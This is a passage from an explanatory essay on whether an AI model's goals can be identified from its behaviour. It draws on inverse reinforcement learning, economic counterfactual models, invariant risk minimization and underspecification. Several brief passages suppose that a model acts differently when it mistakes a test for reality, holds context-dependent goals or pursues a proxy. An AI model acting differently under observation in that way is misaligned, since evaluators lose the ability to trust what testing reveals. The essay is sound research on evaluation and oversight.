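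These are all worst cases, and one could object that they are contrived, since nobody's preferences involve a reward of 900 followed by a penalty of 1000, and an algorithm that favoured modest rewards would never propose them. Skalse and Abate concede that restricting the candidate rewards may remove the counterexamples, as long as the true reward is still among the candidates. Their negative theorems show that no guarantee exists for all rewards, but not that errors are usually large. The empirical evidence they cite in their longer 2024 account is milder. In 2021, Lawrence Chan and colleagues tested many models from behavioural psychology and found that a wrong model of behaviour can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves.

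An investigator studying an AI model has an advantage over someone studying people: they can build the environment and know exactly what each action leads to. But the model chooses its actions according to what it expects them to lead to. If it mistakes a staged test for a real situation, or a real situation for a staged test, the investigator's dynamics will correctly describe the environment but not the expectations the model acted on.

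## Proofs about what added variation restores

Two rewards can explain an agent's behaviour equally well under one set of conditions but lead to different behaviour under another. An observer who watches the agent pursue the same goal under both sets of conditions can rule out any reward that explains its behaviour under only one.

In the two-state world, R and R' lead to the same behaviour when the discount factor γ is 0.5, although R gives 1 for every step that ends in s2 while R' gives 3 for entering s2, −1 for each step of staying there and −4 for leaving. Now let the agent plan further ahead, with γ = 0.9:

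| Plan | Total under R | Total under R' |
|---|---|---|
| From s1, go to s2 and stay | 10 | 3 + 0.9 × (−10) = −6 |
| From s1, stay in s1 | 0 | 0 |
| From s2, stay in s2 | 10 | −10 |
| From s2, go to s1 and stay | 0 | −4 |

At γ = 0.9, the agent still goes to s2 and stays there under R, but under R' it stays in s1, and leaves s2 if it starts there. This is because the later penalties for staying in s2 now take 9 off the value of entering, which is more than the bonus of 3. They took off only 1 at γ = 0.5. Changing the planning horizon therefore separates two rewards that matched exactly at γ = 0.5.

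An experimenter can rarely change how much an agent discounts the future, but can shorten its horizon by giving each step a chance of ending the task. For an agent with γ = 0.9, a four-in-nine chance that the task ends at each step has the same effect as lowering γ to 0.5.

### When two environments are enough

Even after R' is discarded, infinitely many other wrong rewards fit the behaviour at γ = 0.5. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves when a second environment rules out all of them except those that differ from the true reward by a constant. The proof assumes that the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for varying its actions, which gives every action a nonzero probability, and that the observer knows the size of the bonus. Behaviour in one environment gives the observer information only about the sum of an action's immediate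 reward and the discounted value of the states it leads to. A second environment with a different discount factor or different transition probabilities combines these two parts differently.

Potential shaping allows anyone to add u(s) − γ₁E₁[u(s')] to the reward without changing behaviour in the first environment, where u is any list of one number per state and E₁ is the average over the states that the action can lead to. In the second environment, adding w(s) − γ₂E₂[w(s')] has no effect either. A change to the reward goes unnoticed in both environments only if it has both forms, so that

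u(s) − γ₁E₁[u(s')] = w(s) − γ₂E₂[w(s')]

for every state and action. Cao and colleagues call the pair of environments value-distinguishing if this equation can hold only when u or w is constant. The observer can then recover the reward up to a constant, meaning a number added to every step, which no behaviour could reveal.

The two-state world passes this test with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9. Let d be u(s2) − u(s1) and e be w(s2) − w(s1). Comparing steps that start in different states and end in the same one gives d = e. Comparing steps that start in the same state and end in different ones gives 0.5d = 0.9e. Both equations hold only if d and e are zero, so u and w are constant.

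Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the definition into a test that a computer can run. They write the coefficients of the equation into a matrix with one row for each combination of state and action and one column for each state in each environment, so two environments with X states give 2X columns. The rank is the number of columns left after removing each one that is a combination of those remaining. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2X − 1. One column is always redundant, because constant lists can always satisfy the equation. Any further redundant column means that the observer cannot detect some other change to the reward in either environment. With three environments, the corresponding matrix must have rank 3X − 1.

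Two environments usually supply enough frequencies. Each gives (A − 1)X independent frequencies, so with two or more actions the pair gives at least as many as there are payoffs. The actions must also differ enough in their effects. When Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random worlds with 18 states and five actions, every pair of environments met this condition. So did a pair of ten-by-ten grids that differed only in how often the agent's moves went wrong. A third environment helps only if it reveals a change that the first two do not.

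Which environments the observer has also matters. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with two grid layouts. Feedback in one layout produces a reward that works in both, while even unlimited feedback in the other leaves ambiguity that can cause failures in the first.

Some changes to the reward don't affect behaviour in any environment. If an agent cannot influence the weather, a bonus for sunny days adds the same amount to the value of everything it might do. Rolland and colleagues prove that when the state includes a variable of this kind, no number of environments is enough to identify the reward. In a grid world with wind, adding environments narrowed the set of possible rewards until there were four environments, and adding more did not narrow it further. The remaining ambiguity does not affect forecasts of behaviour unless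 the agent gains some control over the wind.

Both papers also assume that the reward depends only on the state and the action. If it also depends on where a step ends, as in the slippery floor example, the two environments do not share a reward in the sense the theorems require, and combining data from them can lead to a wrong answer. Changing only the planning horizon avoids this problem because the results of each action stay the same.

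### Choosing the environments

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the observer design the environments. Their agent acts perfectly, and its reward depends only on the state. If the observer can set any transition probabilities, a few well-chosen environments are enough to recover the reward as fully as is theoretically possible.

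The observer first pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay or move to the other state in the pair. The agent's choices eliminate half the candidates for the best state, and repeating this finds the best one. The observer finds the worst state in the same way. In every other state, the observer then offers a choice between staying and a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. Each round halves the uncertainty about all the states at once. For a thousand states and an accuracy of a thousandth of the range from worst to best, the procedure takes about 30 environments.

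The constant stays unknown, and so does the scale of the reward, which can never be determined from a perfect agent's behavior. In Cao and colleagues' theorem, the observer can determine the scale by comparing the agent's rewards with a bonus of known size. Amin and Singh also have to exclude an agent with no preferences, since it could happen to behave like any other agent.

Real experimenters have less freedom, and Amin and Singh consider one who can only move the walls of a maze. An agent that always takes the shortest path to a square x may value only x, or it may also value a square y along the way. Moving the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most four can show how the agent ranks them. Amin and Singh prove that always picking the maze guaranteed to rule out the most remaining possibilities takes only a logarithmic factor more mazes than the best possible strategy.

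A recent extension makes this practical for agents whose behaviour varies randomly. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate how much more the observer would learn from each available environment and pick the most informative. Choosing among 100 random mazes, their method needed 20 demonstrations to match what cycling through the mazes achieved with 100. It often chose mazes whose walls blocked off every goal. The agent wandered at random in these, which revealed that it valued all reachable squares equally. This version of the method chose mazes actively from the start, but the proof applies only if the method first cycles through all the environments for a period. With that period included, the method needed about 60 demonstrations to catch up. Choosing among the available environments can't remove errors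 about parts of the reward that none of them reveals.

### Identified but poorly measured

The rank condition assumes unlimited data, and it can hold even when the environments barely differ. Discount factors of 0.5 and 0.51 satisfy it in the two-state world. But the observer has to divide by the difference between them, which is 0.01 instead of 0.4, so sampling errors have roughly 40 times the effect. Compensating for that takes roughly 1,600 times as many observations.

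In *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, Liu and Lin (2026) study firms whose profits depend on what their rivals do, assuming that a firm's profit function stays the same across all the observed conditions. They write that "Identified is not the same as measured": an effect that the data can determine in principle may still take far more data to estimate when rivals' behaviour varies little. If an effect depends on one rival's action, reducing the variation in that rival's behaviour tenfold means the economist needs about a hundred times as much data. If the effect depends on two rivals jointly, the economist needs about ten thousand times as much.

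Liu and Lin apply this to American Airlines and its rival Southwest. Southwest was active in 95.4% of the 2,204 combinations of route and quarter they examined, so the data contain little information about what American would earn without it. Even the best-measured effect that depended on Southwest had an uncertainty interval about six times as wide as the range of observed behaviour. Shrinking the interval to that width would take about 35 times as much data. Testing an AI model in many environments that differed only slightly would lead to the same problem.

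### Using assumptions instead of more data

An observer with only one environment can still reach a unique answer by restricting which rewards it considers. Several such restrictions are common, and they fail in different ways.

Economists often fix some payoffs. In the two-state world at γ = 0.5, setting both payoffs for going to s1 to zero gives R. If the true reward is R', an observer who assumes R will predict that the agent stays in s2 when its horizon lengthens to γ = 0.9. The agent will leave instead, and the observer could not have foreseen this from the original data.

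Another option is to exclude variables, for example by assuming that the reward depends on the current state and not on the action. The same data then imply that a period in s2 is worth 2 more than a period in s1. Cao and colleagues show that behaviour can sometimes refute this assumption. In the two-state world, the assumption implies that the agent goes to s2 equally often from either state, so an agent that went there 60% of the time from s1 and 90% from s2 would contradict it. But an agent that follows R' with γ = 0.5 goes to s2 73% of the time from both states, so its behaviour is consistent with the assumption even though its reward depends on the action.

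A known deadline can also help an observer infer an agent's reward. An agent with ten steps left plans over ten steps, then over nine, so the observer can see it plan over many horizons in one environment. Cao and colleagues prove that the observer can recover the reward up to a constant if the reward is the same at every step, the observer knows the value of the final state, and different actions lead to sufficiently different amounts of time in each state. The inference fails if the reward changes over time. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces the assumption of a constant reward with weaker assumptions, for example that the reward changes only a few times.

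The observer can also assume a functional form for the reward. Rolland and colleagues simulate a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity changes for reasons outside its control. The model has 400 states, and two environments are not enough to identify the reward, because their matrix has rank 552 and identification requires 799. They then assume that the reward is a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, and the two environments determine the three unknown weights exactly. If a real firm also cared about something else, such as its reputation, the calculation would still return three weights, but they might be wrong.

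Restrictions can reduce how much variation the observer needs. In a market with ten possible states and three rivals, each of which may be in or out, the observer needs at least nine different patterns of rival behaviour, along with a change in the transition probabilities, to identify a firm's profits without restrictions, according to Liu and Lin's formula. If each rival has a separate effect on profits, five patterns are enough.

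Observing the agent in several environments also requires assuming that its goal stays the same, but the data can often test this assumption. In the two-state world, two discount factors give four frequencies, while only three numbers are needed to describe the reward up to a constant. If no reward fits all four frequencies, at least one assumption is wrong. Fixing the payoffs for going to s1 provides no such check, so added variation is usually the more credible approach where it is available.

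### Stable predictors in supervised learning

These theorems concern an observer who studies an agent. The closest results about the training process come from supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict labels from examples. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that recognises cows by the green pastures behind them and fails when a cow stands on a beach. If 80% of the cow photographs from one country show pasture and 90% of those from another do, the link between grass and cows varies by country, while the link between a cow's shape and the label stays the same. Shuffling the photographs together, as is common, destroys the information about which link varies.

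In their numerical example, X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. Y equals X₁ plus noise, and X₂ equals Y plus noise with a variance of 1. X₁ and the noise in Y both have a variance of 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second. Predicting Y from X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both environments. Predicting Y from both variables is more accurate, but the coefficient on X₂ is 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. This change suggests that relying on X₂ may lead to poor predictions in a new environment.

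An older method, invariant causal prediction, searches for a set of variables that predict the target with the same distribution of errors in every environment. It needs variables that are meaningful on their own, unlike the pixels of a photograph. Invariant risk minimisation instead trains a network to compute features for which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment.

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) calculate how many environments invariant risk minimization needs to learn a predictor that uses only reliable features. Reliable features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while the relation of misleading features to the label varies. They assume unlimited examples from each environment. If the observed data are a linear function of the features, the method finds the best such predictor when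 there are more environments than misleading features. Otherwise, it uses some of the misleading features.

This threshold exists because misleading features that each vary between environments can still look stable in combination. Suppose grass and fences are both correlated with cows, with strengths of 0.8 and 0.2 in one country and 0.6 and 0.4 in another. The strengths sum to 1 in both countries, so a classifier that adds the two features looks stable. In a third country with strengths of 0.7 and 0.5, the sum is 1.2 and the classifier no longer looks stable. Each added environment imposes one more equation on such combinations, so the number of environments has to exceed the number of misleading features. Two environments can be enough for inferring rewards because each supplies many equations, one for every state and action. A photograph may contain thousands of misleading features, but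 few datasets come from that many distinct environments.

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that when the data depend on the features in a nonlinear way, some predictor scores almost perfectly on the training objective and behaves almost exactly like the reliable one in training, yet relies on misleading features in environments that are different enough. If the misleading correlations reverse there, its accuracy falls to nearly zero. The theorem shows only that such a predictor exists, and whether training finds it depends on the inductive bias of the training process.

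Invariant risk minimization itself can also be at fault. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that its practical version can miss simple invariances and generalise worse than ordinary training. The paper traces one such failure to how the method defines an invariant predictor, and finds that the training environments were representative enough.

### What changes when the agent is a neural network

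The reward theorems apply most directly to testing a finished model. They assume that the model has one fixed goal and acts close to optimally, and that the dynamics are known. Any of these assumptions may fail for a neural network.

If nobody updates the model between tests, its parameters stay fixed, but its goal may still depend on the context. For example, a model might be thrifty in short tasks and patriotic in long ones. An observer who varied task length to tell which of two rewards fits the model would then also be changing its goal. If no single reward fitted all the behaviour, the observer would notice the problem. Otherwise, the observer could infer a reward that doesn't describe the model in either kind of task.

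The model may also fail to adjust to a change that the observer knows about. Suppose a network learned at γ = 0.5 to go to s2 73% of the time, and keeps doing so out of habit when the experimenter lengthens the horizon to γ = 0.9. An observer who applied the theorem would conclude that its reward was R, up to a constant, whatever reward it had learned from. The data would also pass the consistency check, since R fits all four frequencies. To rule this out, the experimenter would need separate evidence that the model represents the new conditions correctly and adjusts its plans to them.

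Unfamiliar conditions may also reduce the model's skill, and an observer could mistake the resulting errors for preferences. The assumption about the model's skill may be the least demanding of the three. Villin and colleagues show that their guarantees still hold for an imperfect agent, with an added error proportional to how far the agent falls short of the optimum. Rolland and colleagues extend their results to other forms of random variation in the agent's choices.

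These results are also hard to apply to a system as large as a language model. Rolland and colleagues and Villin and colleagues used at most a few hundred states in their experiments, and they calculated the agents' behaviour from a reward they had chosen themselves. No one can list a language model's states or compute the rank of the matrix for it. An observer would have to describe the reward with a manageable number of features, which again risks leaving out something the model's reward depends on.

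The results on supervised learning are a better guide to the training process, and they are less encouraging. Adding varied examples, including levels that developers choose adversarially, rules out goals that would produce the wrong behaviour in any of them. But training does not solve for a single reward that explains all the environments, so a large network can learn a separate rule for each environment it recognises. Its behaviour in a new environment then depends on which rule it applies.

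## Proofs about predicting new behaviour without knowing the goal

We can sometimes predict what an agent will do without knowing its goal. Suppose the only candidates left after the cheese examples are thrift and patriotism, and a user asks the model to choose between a cheap American car and an expensive imported one. The American car satisfies both goals, so the model should pick it whichever goal it has. This can help with safety, because if every goal in the identified set leads to acceptable behaviour in a new situation, the developer does not need to know which one the model has.

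The idea is old in economics. In 1953, Jacob Marschak advocated solving well-posed economic problems with as few assumptions as possible. In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026) connect his advice to the more recent point that economists can often forecast a policy's effects without identifying every part of their model.

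Economists call a change that has not happened, such as a proposed subsidy, a counterfactual. The data identify the response to a counterfactual if every set of payoffs that fits the data predicts the same response. Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) worked out when this is true in dynamic discrete choice, where observed choices always leave one number per state in the payoffs undetermined.

### Which changes have predictable effects

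In the economists' formula r_a = M_a r_J + b_a, the reference payoffs r_J are unknown, and only b_a depends on how often the agent chooses each action. Suppose a policy adds a known amount g_a to the payoffs of each action. The agent will choose with new frequencies, which give a new list b̃_a, and the formula has to hold for the new payoffs as well:

r_a + g_a = M_a(r_J + g_J) + b̃_a.

Subtracting the original formula gives

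b̃_a = b_a + g_a − M_a g_J.

The unknown payoffs r_J have cancelled. The economist knows everything on the right-hand side and can work out the new choice frequencies from it.

If the policy changes the transition probabilities instead, M_a becomes a different matrix M̃_a, and the same subtraction gives

b̃_a = b_a + (M_a − M̃_a)r_J.

Now the prediction depends on r_J, unless the two matrices are equal. Changing the discount factor causes the same problem because M_a contains it, which is why R and R' lead to the same behaviour at γ = 0.5 but not at γ = 0.9.

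The two-state world at γ = 0.5 shows the difference. Suppose someone pays the agent an extra 2 for every step that ends in s1. An agent in s1 then stays there under both R and R', because staying is worth 4 and a trip to s2 and back is worth 3. Suppose instead that someone blocks the way from s1 to s2. An agent that tries to cross remains in s1 but still receives the usual payoff, because payoffs in these economic models depend on the state and the action, not on the result. Under R, an agent in s2 stays, because staying is worth 2 and leaving is worth 1. Under R', it leaves, because once in s1 it can earn 3 at every step by trying to cross, for a discounted total of 6. Leaving is therefore worth −4 + 0.5 × 6 = −1, compared with −2 for staying.

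Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove results for several other kinds of change:

| Change | Do past choices determine the response? |
|---|---|
| Add a known amount to any payoff | Yes |
| Multiply all payoffs by the same known number | Yes |
| Remove an action, leaving the states and transitions as they were | Yes |
| Add an action | Only if its payoffs and its results are suitable combinations of those of existing actions |
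| Multiply some payoffs but not others | Only under restrictive conditions on the transitions |
| Change the transition probabilities or the discount factor | Only if every M_a stays the same |

If an action is removed, the formula still holds for the remaining actions. An added action is harder to handle, since past choices contain no information about a payoff unlike any the agent has faced.

Data that identify an agent's behaviour may not identify how much the agent gains or loses. If someone doubles every payoff in the two-state world, an agent in s2 stays there under both R and R'. But the value of its situation rises from 2 to 4 under R and falls from −2 to −4 under R'.

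### A firm that can enter and leave a market

Kalouptsidi and colleagues illustrate these results with a simulated firm that decides in each period whether to be active in a market. Demand can be high, medium or low. The firm pays 9 to enter and a fixed cost of 5.5 each period it stays, and receives a scrap value of 10 when it leaves. The economist knows the firm's operating profit at each level of demand but not these three amounts, and has to assume a value for one of them to estimate the others. Setting the scrap value to zero gives an entry cost of −0.5, as if someone paid the firm to enter. Setting the fixed cost to zero gives an entry cost of 113.5 and a scrap value of 120.

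Both wrong answers fit the firm's choices perfectly because they differ from the truth only by potential shaping. One comes from giving the state of being in the market a potential of 10, which reduces the payoff for leaving from 10 to 0. With the simulation's discount factor of 0.95, staying costs an extra 10 − 9.5 = 0.5 per period, and entering earns an extra 9.5, which turns the cost of 9 into a gain of 0.5. The other wrong answer comes from a potential of −110.

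The next table shows how likely the firm is to enter when demand is low, according to the true payoffs and the two wrong versions:

| Change | True payoffs | Scrap value set to zero | Fixed cost set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| A flat subsidy of 0.9 for entering | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Each level of demand becomes equally likely in every period | 87.0% | 87.0% | 87.0% |
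| A subsidy of 10% of the entry cost | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |
| The entry cost of a second, cheaper market | 91.4% | 81.7% | 100.0% |

With the true payoffs, the flat subsidy and the 10% subsidy are the same policy, since 10% of the entry cost of 9 is 0.9. An economist who sets the scrap value to zero estimates the entry cost at −0.5, which turns the 10% subsidy into a small tax, and so predicts that it will discourage entry. An economist who sets the fixed cost to zero calculates the same subsidy as 11.35. In the last row, that economist estimates the second market's entry cost at 63. The firm could then pay 63 to enter and collect 120 by leaving, so the economist predicts that it will enter at every opportunity and leave one period later.

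The change in demand alters the transition probabilities, but all three versions still give the same forecast. The unknown amounts depend only on whether the firm is in the market, and the change doesn't affect which decisions put it there. This assumes that entry costs, fixed costs and scrap values don't vary with demand. If they do, all three forecasts could be wrong.

### Farmland and a fertiliser tax

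The same thing can happen with real data. Kalouptsidi and colleagues studied owners' yearly choices about whether to plant crops on American fields, using satellite-based land records for 515 counties from 2010 to 2013 and a longer period for some of them. The cost of planting depends on how long the field has been out of crops. Following a model that Paul Scott developed in 2013, they first assumed that leaving a field without crops never involves a switching cost. They then re-estimated the model using farmland resale prices instead of that assumption. If a field's price equals its value to its owner, researchers can use prices to find the state values, which they cannot determine from choices alone.

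The same choices have different explanations in the two versions. Owners are less likely to plant after a year without crops than directly after a harvest. With the cost of not planting set to zero, the model can fit this pattern only if planting costs more after a year off, at about $2,584 an acre compared with $722 directly after a harvest. The version with land prices estimates that taking a field out of crops is expensive, and that planting after a year off costs slightly less than planting again immediately ($1,119 compared with $1,229). The second result is more plausible because a year of rest lets the soil recover.

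Both versions predict that a lasting 10% rise in crop returns would increase cropland by the same amount, with an elasticity of 0.57 (roughly, cropland grows 0.57% for each 1% rise in returns). They must agree because the choice data identify how strongly owners respond to returns. Their predictions differ for a fertiliser tax, which changes the cost of planting again immediately by a fraction of what a year of rest saves, because choices do not identify that saving. The version with the zero cost predicts that the tax would increase cropland by 32%, because rest appears to make planting more expensive in that version and the tax therefore acts as a subsidy. The version with land prices predicts that cropland would fall by 16%.

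Kalouptsidi and colleagues tested the zero-cost assumption against the land prices and rejected it. Their alternative also relies on an assumption, about how land markets set prices, and its cost estimates are imprecise. For example, the 95% interval for the cost of planting after a year off runs from $284 to $4,020. So the forecast fall of 16% is not reliable either. But the disagreement shows that a model could pass checks against every observed choice and a correct forecast about crop returns, and still get the direction of the tax's effect wrong.

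### Finding a range of predictions

Even when the data do not identify a response, they may confine it to a range. The 2026 paper by Kalouptsidi and colleagues gives a way to compute that range. The economist lists restrictions that are easy to defend, such as positive entry costs and profits that rise with demand. A computer then searches all the payoffs that satisfy these restrictions and fit the data, and finds the lowest and highest values they give for an outcome such as average welfare.

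Kalouptsidi and colleagues apply this to a 2007 study of export subsidies by Das, Roberts and Tybout. Das, Roberts and Tybout set fixed costs and scrap values to zero, and found that subsidising export revenue gave the highest net return and subsidising the cost of entering export markets gave the lowest. Kalouptsidi and colleagues found that this ranking holds under weaker restrictions, but only if scrap values are the same in every state. Without that assumption, subsidising entry could be the best policy.

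A mild restriction can sometimes determine a prediction even though it leaves infinitely many goals. In the two-state world, let d be the potential of s2 minus the potential of s1, so that R has d = 0 and R' has d = 4. Every reward that fits the behaviour at γ = 0.5 gives 1 − 0.5d more for staying in s2 for a step than for staying in s1. When γ rises to 0.9, choosing s1 over s2 loses 1 − 0.4d, so the agent keeps going to s2 as long as d is below 2.5. Suppose the observer assumes that staying in s2 for a step is at least as good as staying in s1. That rules out every d above 2, and under all the remaining rewards the agent still goes to s2.

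### When the agent's beliefs are unknown

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* drops economists' usual assumption that the agent knows what its actions lead to. In its main theorems, the observer knows the agent's utility, which lies between 0 and 1, but not the agent's world model. A world model is a set of causal equations that determine each variable from other variables and unrecorded influences. The agent chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to its world model.

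The paper assumes that the agent is grounded in its training environment, meaning that for every available decision, its world model assigns the same probabilities to the results as the environment does. Grounding is plausible for an agent that has learned by trying its options many times. But two grounded world models can still make different predictions about conditions that differ from training.

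The preference gap between two decisions is the difference in their expected utility under the new conditions, according to the agent's world model. An agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because some other decision is better in every world model that fits the data. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one. Weak predictability can be enough for safety if the observer can rule out the dangerous decision.

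Theorem 1 deals with a change that fixes some variable Z at a value z, for an agent that sees a context c before it decides. For a decision d, let

- q_d be the probability in training that Z had some other value,
- p_d be the probability that Z = z and the context c occurred together,
- y_d be the average utility when they did.

After the change, the agent's expected utility for d must lie between

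y_d p_d / (p_d + q_d) and (y_d p_d + q_d) / (p_d + q_d).

The observer can rule out a decision d* if and only if the lower limit for some other decision is above the upper limit for d*. Otherwise, there are two world models that fit the training data but rank the decisions differently.

These limits are derived in much the same way as the simple worst-case bound on untested situations. When Z already had the value z, fixing it at z changes nothing, so the agent's experience still applies. In all other cases, the training data do not show what would have happened if Z had been z. We get the lower limit by assuming that those cases would all have had the context c and a utility of 0, and the upper limit by assuming the context c and a utility of 1.

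### A medical AI with two treatments

The paper's example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B. It knows exactly how well both work for the patients in its training environment. The hospital then wants to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a particular level. In training, 40% of patients had that level. Treatment B worked for all of these patients and treatment A for half of them. The system sees no other context, so p_d + q_d = 1 and the limits are easy to calculate:

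- A would work for between 0.2 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 of patients.
- B would work for between 0.4 and 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 of patients.

B's advantage over A in the agent's world model could therefore be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and A's advantage over B could be as low as 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Without any data, both lower bounds would be −1. The data have raised both, but the observer could rule out a treatment only if one of them were above zero.

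The paper constructs two world models that fit the same training data and recommend different treatments. Both contain five equally common types of patient, which the AI system cannot tell apart. The last two columns give the outcome once the drug has fixed everyone's blood pressure:

| Patient type | Had this blood pressure in training? | Outcome in training | First world model, with the drug | Second world model, with the drug |
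|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Only B works | Only B works | Only B works |
| 2 | No | Only B works | Neither works | Only A works |
| 3 | No | Only A works | Only B works | Only A works |
| 4 | Yes | Both work | Both work | Both work |
| 5 | No | Neither works | Only B works | Only A works |

In training, B works for 60% of patients and A for 40%, so the system prefers B. In the first world model, B works for 80% of patients on the drug and A for 20%, so the system still prefers B. In the second, A works for 80% of patients on the drug and B for 40%, so it switches to A. The two models are the same for patients of types 1 and 4, because the drug doesn't alter their blood pressure, but training doesn't constrain what the system believes about the other types.

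The bounds are wide because the blood pressure level was uncommon in training. If the two success rates stay the same and p is the share of training patients with that level, then B works for at least p of the patients on the drug, and A for at most 0.5p + (1 − p). The guaranteed advantage of B is 1.5p − 1, so the observer can rule out A only if p is more than two thirds. At p = 0.8 the guaranteed advantage is 0.2, but at p = 0.1 it is −0.85. A rare context causes the same problem even if the level is common, because q_d makes up most of the denominator when p_d is small.

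### When the observer knows less about the change

It helps if the observer knows that the agent is also grounded in an environment where an experimenter has already fixed some of the relevant variables. For each decision, Theorem 2 then uses whichever environment gives the tightest limit.

The observer can predict much less when the change is unspecified. Suppose the observer and the agent know only that something about how blood pressure arises will be different. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* proves that the observer can never rule out any decision in this case, whatever the training data are, because every guaranteed gap falls to −1. Some knowledge of the new conditions can make the agent partly predictable again. Suppose the hospital moves the system to older patients, 90% of whom have the blood pressure level in question, and tells the system so. The guaranteed gaps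 are then −0.55 for B over A and −1 for A over B. This calculation uses a cruder bound, so an observer may be able to predict the agent even where the bound does not show it.

Both the economists and the computer scientists therefore have difficulty predicting behaviour when the dynamics change. An economist who knows the new dynamics may still need to know payoffs that past choices did not reveal, and an observer who knows the agent's utility may still need to know beliefs that past behaviour did not reveal. For an AI model, both the payoffs and the beliefs may be unknown.

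Developers often change the dynamics when they deploy a model. A coding agent may have practised on copies of a database, where it could undo every deletion, before it starts work on the real one. Its record on the copies can't by itself show how it will behave on the real database, unless every combination of goals and beliefs consistent with that record would lead to the same behaviour there. The agent may still behave just as it did on the copies. If the economists' results carry over to models, the effect of removing a tool is easier to predict than the effect of adding one, as long as the remaining tools work as before.

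### Beliefs about harm and fairness

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* also asks whether an observer can tell if an agent believes its decisions are unfair or harmful. It defines a decision as fair to someone if, in the agent's world model, the utility would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group, such as another sex. The observer knows the group's actual average utility, say 0.7, but the utility in the imagined case could be anything from 0 to 1. The imagined utility minus the actual one is therefore between −0.7 and 0.3. This range always includes zero and is always one unit wide, so behaviour can never show that the agent believes its decision is unfair, or that it is close to fair.

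We can infer more about harm from behaviour. The paper defines the harm of a treatment, compared with an alternative, as how much better off people would have been with the alternative, counting only those who would have been better off. If A would cure 90% of patients and B would cure 60%, then A would cure at least 30% whom B would not. In the medical example, A works for 40% of training patients and B fails for 40%, so choosing B over A could harm anywhere from zero to 40% of patients.

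Both results depend on definitions that compare what happened to someone with what would have happened otherwise. The paper discusses other definitions and notes that behaviour also constrains the agent's beliefs under some of them. Despite the result about fairness, an observer could therefore still detect unequal treatment, for example by seeing that the system gave one group worse treatments on average.

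### How strong the assumptions are

The theorems assume that the AI system maximises expected utility perfectly and has exactly correct beliefs about its training environment. No real system does either, but both assumptions can be relaxed. If the system's probabilities can differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 (measured by total variation distance), the guaranteed gaps in the medical example fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to about −0.55 and −0.88. If the system sometimes chooses a slightly worse option, the observer can rule out a decision only when the guaranteed gap exceeds a margin that reflects the size of those mistakes.

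Other assumptions are harder to relax. The causal equations exclude feedback loops, the theorems assume unlimited data, and the observer has to know the results of every decision, including those the agent rarely takes. A model that developers have trained never to take certain actions, whatever their expected utility, would not fit the framework. But reliable knowledge about causes can narrow the bounds. For example, the observer might know that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery once some recorded variable is taken into account.

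The relaxation that matters most for learned goals allows the system to pursue a proxy. Suppose the medical AI has its own notion of recovery, which includes at least 90% of real recoveries. The guaranteed gaps are then 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64 and 0.9 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.82. The guaranteed gap can never be positive under this assumption, however common the new conditions were in training, because the system might also count every failure as a recovery. The assumption therefore cannot rule out any decision by itself.

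Limiting both kinds of error can make a prediction possible. Suppose that 90% of training patients had the relevant blood pressure, and that B worked for all of them and A for half. Suppose also that the system counts at least 90% of real recoveries, and at most 10% of failures, as recoveries. By the system's own standard, B then succeeds for at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of patients on the drug, while A succeeds for at most 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.595. The observer can therefore rule out treatment A without knowing exactly what the system counts as recovery.

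## Retraining experiments in which only arbitrary choices change

Proofs can show that several goals fit the same data, but not whether training would ever produce more than one of them. Researchers can check this by retraining a model with the same data, architecture and procedure, changing only the random seed, a number that determines arbitrary details such as the model's initial parameters and the order of the examples. They then take the models that score equally well on examples held out from the same dataset and compare them on a stress test, a set of inputs chosen to reveal a particular property. If the models differ on the stress test, the data alone did not determine that property.

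### Underspecification

The founding study is *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020; journal version 2022). They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that score about equally well on held-out data. This is a problem when those predictors behave differently in actual use.

The paper distinguishes underspecification from a more familiar kind of failure. Doctors sometimes mark suspicious skin lesions with ink, and one network learned to rely on the ink. Because the ink predicts the diagnosis in the training photographs, the best-scoring network has to use it, and every retrained copy should have the same fault. When a training procedure is underspecified, a network without the fault can score just as well, and arbitrary details decide which network training produces.

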